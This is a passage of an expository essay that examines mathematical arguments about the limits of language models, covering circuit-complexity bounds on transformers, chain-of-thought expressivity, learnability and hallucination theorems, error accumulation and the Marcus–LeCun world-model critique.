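Most computer scientists believe these conjectures, but nobody has proved them. The theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of weights fails on some problem in NP. Proving this for a fixed number of layers is easier, but still beyond present methods. Papers differ in how clearly they state that their results depend on unproved conjectures. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which studies how to infer what a student knows from a deep tree of prerequisites, separates what its argument establishes from what remains open for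 TC0 in general. *M²RNN* (2026) places the shuffle problem "strictly outside" what transformers can express without stating the condition, whereas *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that this assumes TC0 ≠ NC1.

The permanent is the exception, because two proofs together rule it out without any conjecture. Its formula is that of the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can't compute it if a sufficiently simple rule generates the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers fall within that stricter version of TC0. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 also concerns the permanent, but it doesn't settle the other rows of the table. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it covers circuits that only add and multiply, and circuits that work on bits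 may be much more powerful.

A standard conjecture can also turn out to be false. Since 1999 many hardness results had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that any program for satisfying logical formulas of a certain simple form needs time 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with a faster algorithm (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). This does not affect TC0 ≠ NC1, which is a separate conjecture.

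The new algorithm also shows that a theorem about long inputs may not apply to inputs of practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise prove limits that begin only at some unspecified input length, and they acknowledge that real transformers may solve the same problems when the inputs are small.

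### Five shuffled objects

Suppose five objects stand in the order A B C D E. The first shuffle swaps the first and third, which gives C B A D E. The second moves the first object to the end, which gives B A D E C. The third swaps the second and last, which gives B C D E A. The task is to read a list of *n* shuffles and state the final order. Following a chess game from a list of moves, or a variable through a program, can require the same kind of tracking.

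With two objects, the task is easy in parallel because the only possible change is a swap. A network can count the swaps in any order and check whether the total is odd. With five objects, there are 120 shuffles and their order matters. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object task is as hard as any problem in NC1, whereas with four objects or fewer it stays within TC0.

A network can still save time by merging shuffles. For example, swapping the first and third objects and then moving the first to the end has the same effect as a single shuffle that turns A B C D E into B A D E C. The first layer can merge neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the second can merge those pairs into fours, and so on, so *L* layers can cover 2^*L* shuffles. A network with *L* layers that works this way can't handle a longer list. Cleverer methods might merge more shuffles per layer, but if TC0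 ≠ NC1, no method handles every length with a fixed number of layers.

However, a transformer reaches this limit only on very long lists. Twenty layers are enough to merge about a million shuffles, and large language models have many more than twenty. If such a network loses track after a few dozen shuffles, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, because the same network could succeed with different weights. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length could handle any list. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) is about transformers of this kind.

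The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the order after each shuffle, because it then only has to apply one shuffle to the last order it wrote. A table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every case, so the same small network works for any number of shuffles, as long as it has room to write each order down.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proposed using trained transformers to test the conjectures. If one learned to track shuffles in a single pass and then succeeded on much longer lists than any in its training, this would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. The conjecture is therefore an auxiliary assumption. Such a success would count against it, but the theorem about transformers would still be true.

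### What writing adds

The 2022 proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, as Merrill and Sabharwal stated at the time. Such a model can do more. Guhao Feng, Bohang Zhang and others in 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal later that year, and Li and colleagues in 2024 each proved that it can solve problems as hard as any in NC1 by writing a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

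Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates what a transformer can solve to the number of intermediate tokens it writes before answering. In their proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and repeats. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction moved.

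The hard part is working out what the current cell contains, since the transformer has no tape and must use the text it has produced instead. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* outlines the solution. Attention adds up all the earlier moves to locate the head, finds the last step at which the head was in the same place, and reads the symbol written then.

| Working written for an input of *n* tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
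|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Shuffle tracking and everything else that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, but nothing that takes more than about *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The second and third rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages over the positions tied for the highest score. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that ordinary attention is enough for the result in the last row.

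*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses circuits instead of a Turing machine. Its transformer writes the value of one gate per token, reading that gate's inputs from earlier tokens. A circuit with *T* gates takes *T* tokens regardless of its depth, so a model with few layers can compute a deep circuit by writing more tokens.

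With enough intermediate steps, a transformer can solve linear equations and recognise grammatical sentences at every length. If P ≠ NP, it still cannot solve the problem of satisfying logical formulas, but neither can any other polynomial-time program. At this level, no general limit is specific to transformers. The number of tokens can still be very large, since a method with *n*³ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000.

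These positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their own result. The negative theorems limit trained models directly, because training can't find weights that don't exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* belongs to a newer line of work that proves training does succeed on particular tasks.

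### Composing functions

Another family of proofs needs no conjecture. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a task with two long lists. One might give everybody's father and the other everybody's mother, and the question is who the mother of a certain person's father is. They proved that one transformer layer can't always answer correctly if

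H(d + 1)p < n log n

where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors, p the number of bits in each number and n the number of people on each list.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows the list of fathers, Faye knows the list of mothers, and Xavier knows whom the question is about. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier one message, and neither hears from the other. Even if Grace sends her entire list, Faye doesn't know which man will matter, so her message has to let Xavier look up anybody's mother. Her list could be any of *n*^*n* possible lists, so the message needs *n* log₂ *n* bits. In a single layer, attention has to carry Faye's message, and the left-hand side of the inequality measures how much it can carry.

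For a layer the size of GPT-2 Small's, with 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is 147,648 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of about 11,000 people or more. GPT-2 Small takes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a list that long would not fit.

It also has 12 layers, and a second layer is enough to escape this argument. The first looks up the father, and the second uses his name to look up his mother. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the method to networks with *L* layers by chaining *L* functions and treating each layer as one round of messages. For any fixed number of layers, a network can't solve a sufficiently large chained task unless its width grows enough to match. The result is strong because it covers real multi-layer designs and depends on no unproved assumption. But it too applies to a model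 that answers without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes "his father is Karl" before looking up Karl's mother has split the question into two easy lookups.

### Tasks that cost more than one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from the amount of computation needed to run a language model. They argue that language models and agents built on them cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether others have carried them out correctly.

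These proofs rest on the fact that a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, so it can't complete a task that takes 10^15 operations while generating a single token.

But a model can write more than one token. Seven thousand tokens would supply the 10^15 operations, although a real network would need many more, since it can't devote all its arithmetic to the task. The chain-of-thought theorems show that a suitable network can spread any polynomial-time computation over the tokens it writes. Models often stop writing long before a hard task is finished, but this is a resource limit that rises when developers allow longer answers.

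Tools weaken the conclusion further. An agent can write a ten-line program and leave the 10^15 operations to an ordinary processor. It can also pass a proof to Lean instead of checking the steps itself. Even without tools, checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed transformers that evaluate any threshold circuit of a given depth in one pass. A logical formula written as an AND of ORs is such a circuit, so a single pass can check a proposed solution to a formula that it could not have solved.

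The amount of computation a task requires doesn't explain most hallucinations either. A model that invents a reference or gets a birthday wrong has not run out of operations. Sikka and Sikka's argument is convincing for a bare network that has to do a long calculation in a short answer, but not for agents in general.

### Networks without a fixed depth

Developers can also change the architecture. Recurrent networks update an internal state after every token, so they are well suited to tracking a sequence of changes. But they were slow to train because they had to process tokens one after another. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, and *M²RNN* proposes a more powerful recurrent layer for large models. Both papers cite the shuffle problem as a reason to go beyond the plain transformer.

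The largest developers may have begun to do so too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". Networks of this type pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The 2022 theorem still applies, with a greater depth, if the number of repetitions has a fixed maximum, but not if it can grow with the length of the input. A critic who relies on TC0 therefore has to say whether "language model" includes such designs.

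### Why no such theorem could rule out a discovery

These theorems show that a network with a fixed number of layers can't be right about every input of every length if it answers without writing out its working. This is narrower than the claim that language models can't reason, which people sometimes cite the theorems to support. The theorems don't apply to language models that write out their working, and nobody needs those models to be right about every input of every length.

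The theorems also don't apply to any single problem. TC0, P and NP classify infinite families of questions, and any finite list of questions belongs to all three, because a circuit can contain the answers. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a single task, unlike deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, which is a family with one question for each formula. Some network of modest depth would write out the proof token by token. Before November 2026, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that anyone would find such a network by training, but no theorem about expressivity could have shown that no such network existed.

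## Proofs about learning, and the claim that errors cannot be removed

Weights that solve a task are no use if training can't find them, and a model that has learned a task may still make mistakes. Several papers use mathematics to argue that nobody can train a system to behave like a person, or that language models will keep making errors however large they get. The mathematics is mostly sound, but there is dispute about whether its premises describe language models and the questions people ask them.

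### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. Ingenia has error-free data about what people do in different situations, may use any learning method that exists now or ever will, and can assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They call the task AI-by-Learning:

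- A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. Out of a fixed set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B_s* is human-like in that situation.
- Ingenia can sample pairs of a situation and a behaviour from a distribution *D*, and has a limit *K* on the length of the program.
- The goal is a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. A program that picked behaviours at random would score |B_s|/|B|, and ε(n) is the required improvement on that score, which can be as small as 1/n^d for some fixed *d*. Suppose ten behaviours in a thousand are human-like, *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2. Picking at random then scores 1%, and Ingenia's program has to score 1.0001%. The learning method may also fail most of the time, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too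 fast as *n* grows.

According to their theorem, even this is intractable. The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a set of random strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a limit *k* on program size. Either some efficient program within the limit labels every string correctly, or no program within the limit is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 100 and δ = 1/2, that threshold is about 50.1%. The problem is to tell which case holds.

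A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem too:

- Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set *K* = *k*, and run the method.
- Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
- If that program does noticeably better than 50%, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

The answer will nearly always be right, because in the "chance" case there is no good program to find, and in the "perfect" case the method would find one often enough. But Hirahara proved in 2022, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm, with a small chance of error, for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no such algorithm. This conjecture,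 written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and Guerzhoy lists both among the unproved assumptions behind arguments of this type.

### What the proof leaves out

The usual objection is to how the proof defines *D*, not to the conjecture. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that *D* changes its meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues first use it for the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour well and fail on the strings without contradicting the proof. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every pattern that a fast program can produce, which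 computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still works, although neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows. That answer doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which the same proof would make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, a task that is easy at any size.

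Hirahara's paper reveals a further weakness. In its "perfect" cases, the right label depends only on whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd. As Hirahara notes, standard algebra quickly finds such a rule that fits the samples. The hard part is telling whether a very short program can express it. Writing down the relevant positions takes about *n* bits, so the difficulty disappears if *K* is comfortably larger than *n*. A network with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has over a trillion bits, while a prompt of a million tokens has about 17 million. These cases therefore don't show that learning is hard for a learner the size of a language model. Cryptographic assumptions imply that some other patterns are hard to learn even without a tight size limit, so a different proof could avoid this weakness. But that proof would also be about arbitrary patterns.

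Human behaviour might include the hard patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, and that human reasoning has no fixed range of topics. Someone might infer that *D* contains the output of every possible program. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and adds that when they follow a complicated one, they usually write down the intermediate steps. Data that include the steps may be much easier to learn from. For example, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers from written working but not from answers alone. One can make the data unlearnable by hiding the steps, for example by including messages encrypted with a secret random key. But other people couldn't predict those messages either, so failing to do so would not make a machine less human-like.

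Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of particular learners. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn from photographs far more easily than a learner without such biases would, because their design suits the structure of natural images.

The theorem also doesn't give the lower limit on the real difficulty that van Rooij and colleagues claim it does. They made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data but harder by demanding a method that works for every distribution, and nobody has shown which change matters more. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats the conclusion that human-level AI is intractable to train and does not answer the objection. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, so whether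 human behaviour is tractable to learn remains open.

### Why every model must be wrong about something

In January 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable. According to Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, they say a language model hallucinates whenever it fails to reproduce the exact output of a function that represents the truth. This can be any function that a program can compute.

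They use diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short version. Put all language models in a numbered list, and all possible questions in another. For simplicity, suppose that the answers are "yes" or "no". Then define the correct answer to each question as the opposite of what the model with the same number says:

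| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | yes | yes |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

The proof uses a numbered list of every model at every stage of its training. It defines the correct answer to each question as the opposite of the answer given by the model with the same number, so model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. The correct answers are computable, because a program can run each model and reverse its answer. More training doesn't help, because the model it produces is also on the list.

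The argument is valid, but its "correct" answers depend on the models' outputs, unlike facts about the world such as Marie Curie's date of birth. The theorem shows that for every list of models, there is some set of answers that each model gets partly wrong. This doesn't imply that every possible model gets part of the same set wrong, such as the set of true answers. For any computable set of answers, some program gets all of them right. Mohsin and colleagues also suggest using a list of all programs that run in polynomial time. No polynomial-time program can then compute the correct answers, because it would be on the list and so must get some of them wrong. The theorem then concerns questions that no efficient method can answer in general.

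Mohsin and colleagues then argue that each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Their printed proof contains a slip: it assigns question *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model gets only one question. The claim is still true, because assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on gives every model infinitely many.

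But a model can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. If it is wrong about exactly one string of each length, it makes infinitely many mistakes, yet the chance that a random 100-bit string is one of them is about 1 in 10^30. Web Directions mentions a 2025 paper by Suzuki and colleagues whose title makes the same point, that hallucinations may be inevitable but "statistically negligible".

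Under Xu and colleagues' definition, people and pocket calculators also hallucinate, since neither can compute every computable function. The paper exempts models that receive information about the correct answers from outside, and Web Directions infers that the theorem doesn't apply to models with search, tools or code. That is right about a database that contains the answers, but a model with a Python interpreter is still a program and can be put on the list like any other. The theorem applies to every computable way of answering questions, so it can't reveal a special defect in language models.

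### Saying "I don't know"

Another theorem in Mohsin and colleagues' paper concerns a real question, whether a given computer program will eventually stop. They prove that any language model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, somebody could put the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. Together they would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

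This proof doesn't allow the answer "I don't know." A model that runs the program for a million steps, then answers "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't, will leave many questions open but never give a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse to answer, and regard this as incompleteness. But if hallucination means presenting a false statement as true, a model can avoid hallucinating on undecidable problems, provided it sometimes declines to answer.

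In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result that is closer to actual language models. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It also assumes a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities for statements match how often such statements occur. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If many facts appear only once in the training text, there are probably many more that don't appear at all, and a calibrated model must give them some probability. It can't distinguish these facts from plausible falsehoods, so it will produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appeared exactly once.

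Kalai and Vempala extended the argument in 2025 with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Unlike Xu's theorem, this result predicts an error rate and identifies which facts are at risk. But Kalai and his coauthors don't think hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

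"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the hallucination that survives later training to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing and no chance if it says it doesn't know. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of −0.6 if it answers, while one that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.6.

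OpenAI's figures from September 2025 illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Knowing more does not by itself make a model more willing to abstain. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had answered 53% of the questions in a new knowledge test correctly, the best result at the time. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. Both tests use hard questions and don't let the model search, so these rates don't measure how often people encounter hallucinations in everyday use. But the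 difference between OpenAI's two models shows that the rate of wrong answers can fall by a large factor without any gain in knowledge.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors are built into the way language models write. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. Dziri and colleagues used a similar formula for long multiplication, but LeCun applies it to everything a language model writes.

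The effect is large even if *e* is only 1%. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the model, or a program that works with it, catches and repairs 99% of the errors, which reduces *e* to 0.01%.

| Steps | Chance of success without repair | Chance of success with 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

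With repair, an answer can be about 100 times longer before the same exponential decline sets in. Each further check multiplies this benefit. With three checks that each catch 99% of the remaining errors, a task of a million steps succeeds 99% of the time. This assumes that the checks miss different errors, which is doubtful if the same model does all the checking.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which how errors accumulate depends on how strongly distant parts of a text depend on one another. If each part depends mainly on its neighbours, as Majumdar assumes for computer code, the accumulated error stays below a fixed bound. If every part depends on many others, as in a long piece of free writing, the error has a lower bound. A perfect checker that occasionally corrects the text reduces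 the error.

LeCun's formula also requires errors to be independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that a model never errs on half of all problems and errs in 2% of the steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 50%. When errors cluster like this, long answers are much more likely to be free of errors on average, although retrying barely helps with the difficult half.

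The weakest assumption is that a model can never get back to the set of correct answers after leaving it. In a chain of thought, a model can write a wrong intermediate result and correct it before answering. If the final answer is right, the model never left the set by LeCun's own definition. Such a model still writes one token at a time. Developers made this kind of correction possible mainly through further training and longer answers, without the redesign LeCun thought necessary.

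There is also no reason to treat *e* as fixed. GPT-2 Small wrote about 246 tokens of working for each nine-digit product, and its accuracy rounded to 100%. If every wrong token would have made the answer wrong, its error rate must have been below about 1 in 50,000 tokens. The task was narrow and the training heavy, but the network was tiny by current standards and had no checker. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 shows how much a checker adds. Without any repair, a 50% chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have required an error rate below about 1 in 25 million lines. Lean allowed Claude and Alpöge to work with a much higher error rate.

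Mathematics is a favourable case because Lean catches every invalid step. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents mainly on software tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. If the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length, or 19 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results fit a constant failure rate fairly well.

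So the formula may roughly describe how one agent's success declines as tasks get longer. But the failure rate differs greatly between agents. METR found that the length of task the best agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated this length at more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error because it had few tasks that long. If each agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the chance of failure per minute had dropped from about 1.2% to about 0.1% in a year. LeCun's argument would support a claim of "never" only if something stopped this rate from falling further, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

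Errors can also accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Web Directions describes a proof by Hector Zenil of King's College London about a model trained repeatedly on its own output. If the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero, the model drifts from the original distribution and its quality collapses. Zenil states that the result doesn't cover systems that keep receiving outside information, for instance from a proof checker. Current reward training uses such outside checks, so the theorem explains why developers need them but doesn't show that models can't improve through their own attempts.

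### Are there ceilings that scale cannot raise?

Besides the theorems about hallucination, Mohsin and colleagues argue that a finite model cannot store unlimited knowledge. About 2^c different models can be described in *c* bits. There are far more possible sets of answers, so most sets don't match any model of that size exactly. For example, a network with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes about 1.1 trillion bits to describe. There are 2^(2.2 trillion) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to all strings of 41 bits, which is about five characters of text, so networks of this size can reproduce only a tiny fraction of those assignments.

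But almost all of these assignments are random. Much of what people want to know follows patterns, which a model can store in far less space. Dates and other arbitrary details don't follow patterns, but a model can look them up. The limit also rises with the number of parameters, so it is a resource limit and gives no reason to think scaling must stop helping.

Mohsin and colleagues also estimate how much training a model needs to learn arbitrary facts. They state that learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error probability of at most ε and a confidence of 1 − δ takes at least on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) examples. For a million facts, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 180 billion examples, leaving aside a constant factor. This can't be right if the examples are free of errors, because a learner then needs to see each fact only once. About 18 million examples drawn evenly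 at random are enough to cover all million facts with 99% confidence. The factor 1/ε² makes sense only if the examples are unreliable. It is still true, as Kalai and Vempala also point out, that a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact it has never seen.

The other limits the paper describes concern long inputs, reasoning, retrieval and the combination of text with images. They depend largely on how developers currently build and train models. For example, models use long inputs poorly, in part because their training data contains too few of them. Mohsin and colleagues suggest remedies, including a training schedule for long inputs and more selective forms of attention.

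Majumdar looks for a limit in the task instead of the model. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the desired output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of this uncertainty the prompt removes. Majumdar calls their ratio the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Suppose a traveller asks when the next train leaves. There are eight equally likely answers, and the details in the question narrow them to two. H(Y) is 3 bits, the question removes 2 of them, and R* is 2/3. R* is the share of the uncertainty that the question removes, not a success rate, since the best guess between the remaining two times is right only half the time. The theorem is that no model's output can carry more information about the right answer than the prompt does. It applies to any architecture at any scale, and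 to a railway clerk who has only the question to go on. If the model looks up the timetable, R* rises to 1.

Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more context could close and a part that nothing can close, because the right output depends on taste. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have no gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a gap that documents or further tests could in principle close, while creative writing has a permanent gap.

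The result depends on the assumption that the model knows nothing relevant beyond the prompt. That is reasonable for a traveller's unstated destination or a reader's taste, but wrong for facts the model learned in training, because its weights contain information that the prompt lacks. Majumdar includes missing world knowledge among the things that lower the ceiling for factual questions, but it does so only when the knowledge is missing from the weights as well as the prompt.

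Majumdar also derives a scaling law from further assumptions about how the parts of typical outputs depend on one another. It resembles the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to their experiments, except that the loss depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or training text, rather than on the sum of two terms. Under this law, the loss cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains once the model has read the prompt.

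As an illustration, Majumdar compared the best scores on four types of test and how closely the leading models' scores were bunched, since tight bunching suggests that progress has levelled off. On the mathematics tests where progress had levelled off, the top scores were nearly perfect. On most writing tests and some tests with ambiguous questions, progress had levelled off well below the maximum score. This pattern fits the theory, but inconsistent graders or faulty answer keys could also produce it. To separate these explanations, researchers could add the missing context to the ambiguous questions and see whether the scores rise.

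## The argument of Marcus and LeCun that world models are missing

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun each argue, without theorems, that intelligence requires a world model and that training on text doesn't produce one. They disagree about what a world model is and recommend very different remedies, so a result that refutes one of them may not affect the other.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of things in some part of the world. A database of people and their addresses is a world model, and so is the part of a video game that stores each character's position and what the player is carrying. An ant has a very simple one, an estimate of its own position that it updates as it wanders and uses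 to walk straight home. People build world models when they read a story and keep track of who is present, who has the wallet and who is shouting at whom.

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To deal reliably with a changing situation, a system needs a stable record of the things in it and has to update that record as they change.
2. Language models learn which words tend to follow which. They don't build such a record from this, even when the training text contains everything they would need.
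3. Language models are therefore unreliable wherever they can't imitate something in their training text.

Chess is his main evidence for the second premise, because its rules are short, fixed and easy to find, and the training text probably includes millions of games. The opening is easy to imitate, because White has only 20 possible first moves and thousands of web pages give the next move in famous openings. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT told Marcus correctly, with a good explanation, that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that one of his readers sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan,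 2026) reports that leading models still sometimes made illegal moves in July 2026.

Marcus also blames invented facts on missing world models. His example is a language model that described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British. Kalai and Vempala's theory of hallucination doesn't explain this mistake, because it covers facts that appear only once in the training text. Thousands of web pages discuss Shearer, and Wikipedia correctly says that he was born in Los Angeles. But the example shows only that the model's recall is unreliable. Losing track of a chess position is a different fault, because the position changes with every move, while Shearer's birthplace is fixed. Marcus can treat the two as one problem because his definition of a world model is broad enough to include a database. Yet a search engine can supply a birthplace, as he partly concedes, even though it can't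 keep track of a game.

Marcus proposes joining neural networks to symbolic programs. His example is the chess program Stockfish, which stores which piece is on which square. Ordinary code uses this record to work out the legal moves and search through their consequences, and a neural network evaluates the positions. Stockfish won't play an illegal move, however badly the network judges a position, because the search considers only legal moves. But programmers had to describe the board and the rules in code. They can do that for chess in a few pages, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a kitchen or a divorce. Marcus calls this kind of work "laborious and difficult", and Dreyfus thought that for everyday life it could never be finished.

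### Does a world model have to be visible?

Marcus argues, in part, that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything it knows about a given person, or to the procedure that updates that knowledge. He is right that the parameters aren't labeled. But nobody can point to such a place in a reader's brain either, and Marcus doesn't doubt that readers have world models. Not being able to find such a record in a network therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a world model.

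The stronger part of Marcus's case is that language models don't behave as if they had a stable record. This is testable, and their illegal chess moves support it, though less than they seem to. A model that receives a game as a list of moves can't see the board. Marcus writes that no experienced player would try to jump a queen over a knight, which is true of someone looking at a board, but most casual players would soon lose track of the pieces playing blindfold. The comparison isn't exact, because the model can reread the list. Even so, working out a position from a list of moves resembles tracking shuffled objects, which gets much easier for a transformer that writes down the new arrangement after each step. A fair test would let the model write down the position after each move.

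Marcus also mentions an exception, a 2023 report that a network trained on moves from the board game Othello had formed a model of the board. He calls this the only solid result of its kind that he has seen. If the result is right, predicting a sequence can produce a world model, and Marcus has to argue that this doesn't happen in richer domains.

### Are human world models any better?

Scott Alexander answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had written that newer versions of GPT made fewer mistakes but still had the same underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Alexander replied that people have world models only in a loose sense, and that human thought is a mess of learned patterns that comes close to a proper model when it is working well.

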